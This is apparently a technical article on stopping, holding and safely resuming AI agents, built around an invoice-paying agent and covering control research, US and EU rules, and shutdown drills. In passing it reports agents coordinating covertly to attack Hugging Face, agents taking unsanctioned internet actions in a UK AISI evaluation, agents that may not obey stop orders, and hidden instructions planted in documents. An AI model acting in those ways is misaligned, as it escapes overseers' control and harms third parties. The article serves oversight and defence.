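The experiment had 864 runs, 576 of them with this enforcement. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the runs without it. Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When a service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also explained which safe alternatives were available. Checking whole plans contributed little, since the agents executed only 21 approved plans in the experiment. Most of the benefit came from the checks before each action and the guidance on alternatives.

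In the test closest to a resumption, Ma and colleagues changed the agent's authority after its plan had been approved. They scripted 112 operations in which, for example, the authority had been revoked or had expired, or the service that could confirm it was down. A version of ARGUS that checked authority only at the beginning rejected none of them. A version that checked again before each operation rejected all 112 and still allowed all 16 recoveries in which the authority remained valid. In a payment test, a fee rose from 20 to 21. The new fee was within the permitted limit, but it needed new approval because the earlier approval covered a fee of 20.

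These were scripted tests on a single machine with a simulated payment system. They show what each version checks, but they don't measure how fast a revocation would reach a bank. They do support letting the invoice agent keep its old plan as a suggestion, while requiring every payment to have a newly issued credential and an approval that matches the current amount and account.

### One approval, several restarts

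A carefully limited authorization still fails if two processes can use it. Khan examined this in *Resume Means Resume*, a preprint from August 2026 about what agent frameworks do when a run continues. It sets out six properties that a framework should have:

- It continues from the last recorded state and doesn't start again from the beginning.
- It carries out each external side effect at most once, however often the run stops and continues.
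- If somebody deliberately answers the same question in two ways to create two branches, each branch follows its own answer.
- It rejects a malformed checkpoint and doesn't save it.
- It uses each approval for only one resumption, and a repeated delivery of the same answer has no effect.
- It makes the same decision about what to repeat whenever the saved records are the same.

Khan tested five frameworks with programs that contain no model:

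| Framework and version | Main finding |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Ignores a second answer meant for a new branch, saves malformed state without warning and repeats recorded work after a SIGKILL |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeats code that comes before a wait, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeats completed steps, although its documentation promises that it won't |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Can't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
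| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Rejects altered state with an error, the only one of the five to do so |

No two frameworks behaved alike, so a developer who moves a payment workflow from one to another can lose a protection without getting an error message.

The most serious result for a stopped agent is that one approval can let the same action happen several times. Using an approval twice in succession caused no second effect, but when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each could carry out the approved action. In 36 of 40 test settings every process did so, and in the other four at least 93% did. With two processes on separate computers, the action happened twice in all 10 repetitions. If three processes resumed a run with one approved payment of 12,400 euros and each carried it out, they would order payments totaling 37,200 euros.

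The processes don't have to start at exactly the same moment. Khan found that the longer the approved step takes, the more time a second process has to get through, so a slow bank makes the fault more likely. A retry queue and a process manager that both react to the same stop could easily start two processes.

An idempotency key at the bank would prevent the extra payments, but two processes would still have used one person's approval, and both could go on to other work.

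Khan's repair, part of a program called REMIT, makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before any step runs. The database accepts one claim and refuses the rest. With this check, only one process acted in each of the 10 repetitions, including when the processes ran on two computers. Developers have to switch the check on. If a process claims the approval and then crashes, the approval is used up even though the work isn't done. This is the right way for a payment to fail, because a person can look at what happened and approve it again.

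Khan, the preprint's only author, designed the properties, the tests and the repair. The code is private until publication, although reviewers can ask for it. Khan proved the six properties for a formal model, not for the whole of REMIT, and doesn't estimate how often the faults occur. However, the approval fault is easier to accept than a claim about frequency would be, because its mechanism is simple and any developer can test for it in the framework they use.

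### The US practices of October 2026

Official guidance also treats a restart as a separate decision. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in "super intelligence training and evaluation". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The term therefore doesn't mean that the systems are more intelligent than people.

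The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, and they "may also apply to deployers". Four parts bear on a resumption:

| Part | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials they accessed. Have a policy for monitors that fail or that somebody tampers with |
| Evidence | Keep the model, the checkpoints, the environment and the logs, including actions that the controls refused |
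| Containment | Rebuild from verified versions. Confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work before the restart |
| Decision | Record the decision to recover and the risk that remains. Start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk |

Under the containment practice, operators should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. According to National Law Review, the agencies want people to verify the key facts, and want any model used for a cross-check to come from a different family than the agent's. A summary of the failure written by the invoice agent's own model wouldn't meet that standard for the approver's report.

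One risk assessment can cover several runs, so leadership doesn't have to sign off on every restart. In a company with many agents, the directors could decide which kinds of agent may resume and under what conditions, and let the head of accounts payable decide whether to resume a single stopped invoice run.

TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticizes the practices for neglecting the companies that use agents or are harmed by them. According to the piece, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent. The recommended monitoring covers the model, the harness, the computer and the network, but not identity (the tokens and access grants an agent uses to act). The definition of an incident also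 excludes actions that an attacker caused with planted text, such as an invoice agent following hidden instructions in a supplier's document.

The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a company that sells incident detection and response, wrote the piece and benefits if companies worry about these gaps. Part of the criticism is also too strong if it suggests that the government ignores identity, because the practices call for revoking credentials and the May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and their partners asks for strong identity management. But NIST's own findings support the main point. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop listed credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions among the areas that need more attention. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) leaves clarifying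 the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users to future work.

Until that guidance exists, a company that uses agents can, with little effort, follow TechRadar's most relevant advice and review every access grant again before switching an agent back on. Even if the supplier says it has repaired the model, the agent may still have a permission it should have lost.

### Approval by habit and the cost of long holds

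An approver who almost always says yes will eventually stop reading the requests. If 20 requests arrive each working day and one in 200 conceals a serious problem, the approver sees a bad one about once every ten working days, after approving about 199 harmless ones. A longer form makes this worse if most of its fields are the same every time.

The most effective remedy is to ask for approval less often. Software can restart an agent after a harmless crash without involving anyone, so the approver only handles cases that follow a stop order. The form should show what differs from the normal state, not the entire log, and should have no preselected answer. It can also require a fact the approver has to look up, such as the bank's answer about an unresolved payment. Occasional test requests with a planted error would show whether approvers still read them. None of this makes approval reliable,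 so the scope of the authorization matters as much as the approval itself. If the agent may pay at most 60,000 euros after the restart, a careless approval can't cost more than that in payments.

If a hold lasts too long, suppliers go unpaid and some may stop delivering. After a week of manual payments, most of the agent's saved notes on open invoices could be wrong, so it may be safer to start a new run from the invoice register than to resume checkpoint 42. Staff under pressure may also try to get around the hold, for instance by starting the agent under another name.

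Like a hold on a record, a hold on an agent therefore needs a review time and a responsible person. If that person doesn't decide in time, the decision passes to someone more senior and the agent stays held. Releasing the agent automatically at the review time would reward people for not answering. Meanwhile, employees can pay urgent invoices by hand, provided they record each payment where the approver will find it. The company can also authorize the agent to read records and prepare payments for a person to send.

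### The invoice agent's approval form

Suppose an employee in accounts payable ordered the stop at 10:00:00 after noticing that a supplier's account number was out of date. At 10:02:35 the bank reports that it has no payment for invoice 18, and by then this answer is final. The last of the old tokens expires at 10:14:50. At 10:40 the head of accounts payable completes this form:

| Field | Entry |
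|---|---|
| Hold | Version 1, with one stop order |
| Cause of the stop | Outdated account number in the supplier's record, no sign of manipulation |
| Correction | A colleague changed the number at 10:00:45 and confirmed it with the supplier by phone |
| Checkpoint | Number 42 from 09:59:30, checksum correct |
| Calls after the checkpoint | Seven. The bank never made the payment for invoice 18, the database refused the update to the supplier's record, and the other five changed nothing |
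| Unresolved effects | None |
| Changes since the checkpoint | The new account number, which the harness must add to the agent's notes |
| Old access | Both agents' tokens revoked and expired, no use by anyone else found |
| Permitted work | Invoices 19 to 24, up to 60,000 euros in total |
| Excluded | Invoice 18, changes to supplier records, helper agents |
| New credentials | A 15-minute token for reading, and a separate one for each payment |
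| Validity | One start before 11:00, all powers end at 12:00 |
| Remaining risk | Other suppliers' account numbers may also be out of date, so a colleague checks the six accounts before the start |
| Decision | Approved by the head of accounts payable |

Invoice 18 stays on hold until a colleague pays it with a new key and the corrected account number. Leaving it out has little downside, and it is the one payment with a complicated history that the agent has no record of.

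When the operator gives the start command at 10:45, the launcher compares the checkpoint, the software versions, the time and the hold version with the authorization. It then uses a single database operation to mark the authorization as used and the agent as running. If Kubernetes starts a second copy, that copy exits because the authorization has already been used. The identity service issues the new tokens, and the harness adds the recorded outcomes and the new account number to the restored history. The agent then continues with invoice 19.

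If someone had ordered another stop at 10:43, the hold would have been at version 2 and the launcher would not have started the agent. The head of accounts payable would have had to look at the new reason and decide again.

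## Putting the steps in order and testing them

The approval form that the head of accounts payable completes at 10:40 depends on facts from the shutdown, such as the bank's answer about invoice 18. Those facts can be lost if the shutdown steps happen in the wrong order. For example, if the controller deletes the agent's environment before anyone has listed the requests the agent sent, staff may not know to ask the bank about a payment.

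### What has to happen first

| First | Then | What goes wrong in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Write the held entry | End the process | Other software restarts the agent |
| Close the effect gate | Save the state and list open requests | New actions make both out of date |
| Stop issuing tokens | Revoke existing tokens | The agent gets new ones |
| Record unresolved effects | End the process | Traces of some requests disappear |
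| Copy the evidence | Repair or restore anything | The repair changes the evidence |
| Fence the resource | Release the lock | A late write reaches the next user's data |
| Set up a separate identity for queries | Revoke the agent's credentials | The company can't ask the bank what happened |

Before the process ends, the controller should also check the effect record against the process's open connections and the programs it started, because much of that information disappears with the process.

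The identity for queries takes the most preparation, because the company has to set it up before any stop order. It should be read-only, so that a fault in the controller can't move money. It must not be created by exchanging the agent's own token, because revoking that token could revoke the identity too. Some services show a program only the requests it made itself, so the company should check in advance that the new identity can find a payment the agent ordered.

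Steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. At 10:00:00 the controller can write the held entry, close the gate, stop new tokens and refuse lease renewals in parallel. If it has to send these commands one by one, it should close the gate first, because another payment could go through while it's open.

### When the shutdown controller crashes

If the controller crashes partway through the shutdown, another copy has to finish it without confirmation that the last command took effect. The company had the same difficulty with invoice 18, but for the shutdown it can choose commands that are harmless to repeat.

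While the agent is held, the shutdown passes through five states:

| State | What the controller does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Writes the held entry, closes the gate, stops new tokens and lease renewals | Every service has confirmed |
| Draining | Revokes existing tokens, lists open requests and waits for replies | Every request has a reply, or the deadline has passed |
| Securing | Ends the remaining processes, marks requests without a reply as "unknown", fences resources | No process is left, and every resource refuses old tokens or is on hold |
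| Settling | Copies the evidence, queries receivers, frees claims, tests revoked tokens | Every open item has an outcome or a responsible person |
| Settled | Reports to the approver | A person authorizes a resumption or closes the task |

During a shutdown, the controller logs a command as done only after the command has worked, because skipping a command is worse than repeating it. If the controller crashes after the command works but before logging it, its replacement repeats the command. The effect record instead gets an entry before each request, because repeating a payment is worse than making an unnecessary query.

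A command *f* is safe to repeat if carrying it out twice leaves the system in the same state as carrying it out once. For any starting state *s*:

*f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*)

This isn't quite enough. The first controller may only have paused, and it could wake up and repeat *f* after its replacement has carried out a later command *g*. The late repeat must not change anything either:

*f*(*g*(*f*(*s*))) = *g*(*f*(*s*))

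Several obvious commands fail one of these tests, but a small change makes them safe:

| Unsafe to repeat | Safe to repeat |
|---|---|
| Raise the lowest accepted fencing token by one | Set it to at least 34 |
| Release the lease on the supplier's record | Release it if the holder still has token 33 |
| Mark the payment "unknown" | Mark it "unknown" if it is still "sent" |
| Wait 30 seconds for replies | Wait until 10:00:30 |
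| Replace the evidence copy | Write another copy and keep the first |

If the controller sent a command to raise the lowest accepted token by one and then repeated it, the minimum would go from 33 to 35, and the database would refuse the colleague's token 34. Repeating "mark the payment unknown" after the bank had answered would erase the bank's answer.

Repeating the command to close the gate is also harmless until somebody authorizes the agent to continue. After that, a late repeat would stop the agent again. Each command should therefore carry the version number of the held entry, so that the gate can ignore commands from a shutdown that has ended.

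If a service doesn't respond, the controller stays in its current state, alerts a person and carries on with the commands that don't need that service. If it can't reach the gate, for example, it can still disconnect the agent's machines from the network. It should not free the supplier's record just because an attempt to fence it timed out.

### Planned stops and emergency stops

| Step | Planned stop of a trusted agent | Emergency stop of a suspect agent |
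|---|---|---|
| New actions | The gate admits only what the current invoice still needs, then closes | The gate closes at once |
| Credentials | The controller revokes them after the last call | The controller revokes them immediately and assumes that someone has copied them |
| Calls under way | They may finish, up to a deadline | The controller cuts off any that do more harm the longer they run |
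| Saved state | The agent saves a fresh checkpoint | The controller freezes the process and copies it from outside |
| Facts about the work | The agent's notes, checked against the effect record | The gate, the bank and the identity service only |
| Locks and leases | The agent releases them and the controller checks | The controller fences first and puts doubtful records on hold |
| Helpers | They return their results and exit | They stop at the same time as the agent |

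The dependencies are the same in both procedures. In a planned stop, the gate closes later, but still before the agent saves its final checkpoint.

If the order at 10:00:00 had been for routine maintenance and the bank had replied at 10:00:08, the agent could have emailed the supplier at 10:00:10 and completed checkpoint 43 at 10:00:15. That would have left no unresolved effects and no calls missing from the checkpoint.

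An emergency stop gives up these advantages. It loses replies, leaves changes half finished and prevents the agent from explaining its plans. Suppose a company cuts off 50 agents, each with one request under way, and loses every reply. If a person needs 10 minutes to settle each case, the clean-up takes more than eight hours of work.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent's next action is harmful, *H* the damage it would do and *K* the extra cost of cleaning up after an emergency stop. Cutting access is the cheaper choice when

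*qH* > *K*

If the agent could make one more payment of 12,400 euros, which would be lost entirely if it were fraudulent, and the clean-up costs 500 euros, the threshold is about 4%. Nobody can estimate *q* that precisely, but the threshold is so low that anyone who seriously suspects manipulation should choose the emergency procedure.

A planned stop needs a deadline, because a faulty agent may never finish. If the agent misses the deadline or does something unexpected, the controller switches to the emergency procedure. The controller can also combine the two procedures. In the invoice example, it closes the gate and revokes the tokens at once because the account number is wrong, but gives the process 30 seconds because there is no sign of manipulation.

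### Stopping a group of agents

After an agent stops, its helpers and other agents working with it can continue its work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for testing agents as a team and cites METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. A controller that looked only for registered helpers would have missed these connections.

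Stopping a large group of agents one at a time is too slow. At half a second each, the last of 1,200 agents would keep running for 10 minutes and could pass work to other agents or start new ones. A better method is to block the whole group at shared points, such as the effect gate, the identity service and the model servers. This requires every request to identify both the group and the agent.

In a planned stop, the helpers should finish first, because the main agent may need their answers for its checkpoint. In an emergency, the main agent and its helpers have to stop together. If the controller stopped only the helpers, the main agent could start more.

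If the queue is shared, a healthy worker could pick up a job that the stopped agent left behind, so workers should check the held entry before they start a job. The controller should hold back only the messages that belong to the stopped task, not empty the queue, because it may contain other people's work.

How narrowly a company can stop its agents also depends on what it can observe. A Japanese guide, the AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), sorts AI systems by whether operators can observe them and whether operators can control them. Operators who can control a system but not observe it can't identify the cause of a fault, so they take excessive countermeasures. A company in that position may have to suspend every agent at first, while one that can trace requests to a task can let the other agents continue.

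### The invoice shutdown from start to finish

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | An employee orders the stop. The controller writes the held entry, closes the gate, stops new tokens and lease renewals, and puts invoice 18 on hold. Kubernetes sends SIGTERM |
| 10:00:02 | The gate refuses the agent's next call |
| 10:00:05 | The identity service has revoked both agents' tokens |
| 10:00:28 | The controller lists the process's connections and child programs and finds nothing missing from the effect record |
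| 10:00:30 | Kubernetes ends the agent and its helper. The payment becomes "unknown" |
| 10:00:32 | The controller finds the supplier's record complete |
| 10:00:34 | The controller sets 34 as the lowest fencing token |
| 10:00:35 | The controller starts copying the evidence and asks the bank under its own identity. The bank finds no payment, which isn't final yet |
| 10:00:40 | The evidence copy is complete and the agent's lease ends |
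| 10:00:41 | The colleague obtains a lease with token 34 |
| 10:00:45 | The colleague saves the corrected account number |
| 10:00:52 | The database refuses the agent's late update |
| 10:01:10 | The controller tests the revoked tokens. The database refuses them, but the document archive accepts them |
| 10:02:30 | A negative answer from the bank becomes final |
| 10:02:35 | The bank again finds no payment, so the entry becomes "failed" |
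| 10:07:00 | The agent's token expires |
| 10:14:50 | The helper's token expires |
| 10:40:00 | The head of accounts payable authorizes a resumption without invoice 18 |
| 10:45:00 | The operator starts the agent from checkpoint 42 |

#### Ending the process first

Suppose the controller ends the process at 10:00:00 but doesn't write the held entry or close the gate until 10:00:20. At 10:00:05 Kubernetes starts a replacement, which gets a new token and loads checkpoint 42. At 10:00:09 the replacement orders payment of invoice 18 to the old account number.

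The payment has the same idempotency key as before, but the replacement is a new run, so a gate that checks for duplicates only within a run, like SoundGate, lets it through. At the bank, the key only prevents the same payment from being made twice. The bank never received the first request, so it treats this one as the original and sends 12,400 euros of the company's money to an account the supplier no longer uses.

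#### Discarding the records first

Now suppose the company has no effect record, and its only credential for the bank's payment service belongs to the agent. At 10:00:00 the controller revokes that credential and deletes the agent's environment, including the fragments of checkpoint 43. Checkpoint 42, the only remaining record of invoice 18, shows it as unpaid. At 10:01:00 a colleague finds no payment on the bank's website and pays the invoice manually to the corrected account.

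In the example this would do no harm, because the first request was lost. If the request had only been delayed, the bank could have carried it out a few seconds later. The company would then have paid 24,800 euros, half of it to the old account, with no record to explain why.

### What counts as a safe end state

Stopping all activity is a reasonable end state for an agent that pays invoices, but not for every agent. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop. They have rough equivalents for agents:

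| Stop category | Machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removes power from the moving parts immediately | Cut off access at once |
| 1 | Brings the machine to a controlled stop, then removes power | Finish the current action, save, then cut off access |
| 2 | Brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves power on | Pause for approval and keep the credentials |

An emergency stop on a machine must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 1 can be safer than category 0, which cuts the power immediately. A heavy saw blade can coast for a long time without power, but a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it first. Similarly, cutting the invoice agent's connection at once may lose the bank's reply and delay finding out what happened.

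Three hypothetical agents need different end states:

| Agent | Danger of a sudden stop | Safe end state |
|---|---|---|
| Pays supplier invoices | A payment has an unknown outcome, or a supplier waits | No new payments, with disputed invoices on hold |
| Adjusts a hospital patient's infusion pump | The patient loses a necessary drug or keeps getting the wrong dose | The pump runs at a rate set by a clinician, and staff watch the patient |
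| Controls the cooling of a chemical reactor | The reactor overheats | An independent safety system keeps cooling or ends the reaction |

The pump and the reactor still need to be controlled after the agent stops, so the controller must transfer control to the pump's own settings or the plant's safety system as it cuts off the agent. That fallback must work without the agent and be ready in advance. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, also recommends that operators practice essential work without the AI. Otherwise they may come to depend on it too heavily to stop it.

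The piece argues that no single number of seconds proves control. People have to detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the stop and confirm its effect before the harm occurs:

*t*_detect + *t*_decide + *t*_deliver + *t*_confirm < *t*_harm

A 35-second delay may be acceptable for an agent that drafts reports but far too long for one that moves a robot arm. Where harm can occur faster than people can react, Eurasia Review calls for limits set in advance and enforced by mechanisms the AI can't change.

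### The EU and US rules on stopping AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a ...". The article doesn't define a safe state, so a provider has to work out what that means for each use, as with the pump and the reactor.

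The requirement doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the company can still use the wording as a design goal.

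Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. According to Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, the bill would require major AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would give the federal government emergency powers to throttle or stop models. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes the bill's targets as systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

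The Act was still a bill in early October 2026, and ITPro expected it could be months before the president signed any such law. Related proposals include the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for controlling agents, and an AI Emergency Button Act introduced in the House on 24 September. On 16 September, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name as the House bill.

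A shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act would take effect at the model, possibly without warning, and the invoice company would still have to deal with the payment, the lease and the tokens itself. Gartner advises companies to prepare for such shutdowns by making it easy to replace one vendor's model with another's. The company could then keep processing invoices, but an automatic replacement could also restart an agent that a person had stopped. The software that switches models should check the held entry first, and a new model should need the same approval as any other change to a stopped agent's software.

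ITPro also quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who expects smaller companies to suffer more from a shutdown because they are likely to depend on the same few models. For them, a procedure for paying invoices by hand may be more realistic than a second vendor.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire describes a stand-down drill in which an organization tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends giving agents no access until the organization is sure they will obey such an order. Since an operator can't count on obedience, the check that access has ended is the more useful part of the drill.

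Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a more specific version for network operators in November 2026:

1. An authorized employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make. They include a notification to a vendor that hasn't gone out yet and an account update waiting in a queue.
2. The employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through.
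3. Somebody checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

A green light on the control panel isn't evidence that the agent has stopped. Tsipursky recommends a second test, with instructions such as a false company policy planted in a document, and an outside evaluator to confirm the results. The two tests work well together because a company most needs to be able to stop an agent reliably when the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

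For the invoice agent, the company could use a test bank that delays some replies, loses others and occasionally carries out a payment late. It should also run the drill with the agent replaced by a simple program that ignores SIGTERM, keeps making calls and starts helpers, so that the test doesn't depend on a model misbehaving at the right moment.

The US practices of October 2026 recommend testing control measures with both people and AI systems before use. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices recommend using AI systems as attackers only where their actions could not harm critical systems.

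### Injecting faults at each step

A drill in which every service responds normally tests only the easy case. The company should also cause a failure at each step and compare the result with what should have happened:

| Step | Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the gate | The gate goes offline | No payment reaches the bank |
| Waiting for replies | The bank replies just as the process ends | The payment becomes "confirmed" or "unknown", never "failed" |
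| Revoking tokens | The identity service revokes a token but its reply is lost | The controller repeats the command and tests the token |
| Copying evidence | The disk is full halfway through | Nobody treats the partial copy as complete |
| Fencing | The controller crashes just after setting the limit | The limit is still 34 after the repeat |
| Releasing the lease | The command arrives after the colleague has a new lease | The colleague keeps the lease |
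| Querying the bank | "No such payment" arrives too early | Nobody pays again yet |
| Any step | A second controller starts | Both reach the same end state |

Controller crashes are easy to test systematically. If the shutdown uses 12 commands, a program can crash the controller before and after each one, which takes 24 runs. Every run should end with the same tokens revoked, the same claims released and no additional payments. The test should also pause the controller and resume it after its replacement has finished, because a crash alone won't reveal a command that is unsafe to repeat late.

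### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Result in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last effect | From the stop order to the last change the agent causes at any receiver | 0 seconds, since nothing changed after the order |
| Time to certainty | From the stop order until every effect has a known outcome | 155 seconds |
| Tokens still valid | Revoked tokens that at least one system accepts | Two at 10:01:10, none from 10:14:50 |
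| Orphaned locks | Claims that outlast the agent and have no responsible person | One lease, for 10 seconds |
| Unresolved effects | Requests whose outcome nobody knows | One at 10:00:30, none from 10:02:35 |

The company has to measure the time from the stop order to the last effect in the systems that receive the agent's requests. The gate released its last request before the stop order, so its own log would show 0 seconds even if a delayed payment had gone through a minute later. Without fencing tokens, the late update to the supplier's record would have raised the measured time to 52 seconds.

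Eurasia Review warns that an average can conceal delays that exceed a safety limit. Suppose the agent's last effect comes 2 seconds after the shutdown command in 19 drills and 10 minutes after it in another. The average is about 32 seconds, which would appear to meet a 35-second limit. The company should therefore report the longest time and how many drills exceeded the limit.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown is reliable. If it works in all 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successful drills in a row, which is practical only if software runs them. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions in the drills.

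Missing evidence should not count as success. Eurasia Review distinguishes between systems that exceeded their authority, systems that people could not contain in time, and systems for which the evidence is missing or unreliable. In the last case, control is unverified, and the piece recommends reducing the system's permissions until someone can verify control. It also recommends a new assessment whenever the model, tools, permissions or delegation arrangements change.

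### Published results

Few published results cover more than one part of a shutdown. Khan's framework tests don't measure how long tokens or locks persist, and OpenAI's maximum of 35 seconds covers only model output.

Agents in one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. UK AISI reported that it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. That hour doesn't include the time the agents were active before detection.

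Tsipursky asks which network operator can show an independent record of a stopped task, including the delayed work that never ran. No operator appears to have published such a record, and none of the articles proposing these drills reports results.

Surveys suggest that many companies would struggle with such a drill. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Only 11% of respondents automatically block agents that exceed their assigned task, while 38% require human approval first and 24% only record what the agent did. In a WanAware survey reported in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes. These are the respondents' own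 estimates, and WanAware sells monitoring software, so a drill could well produce different figures.
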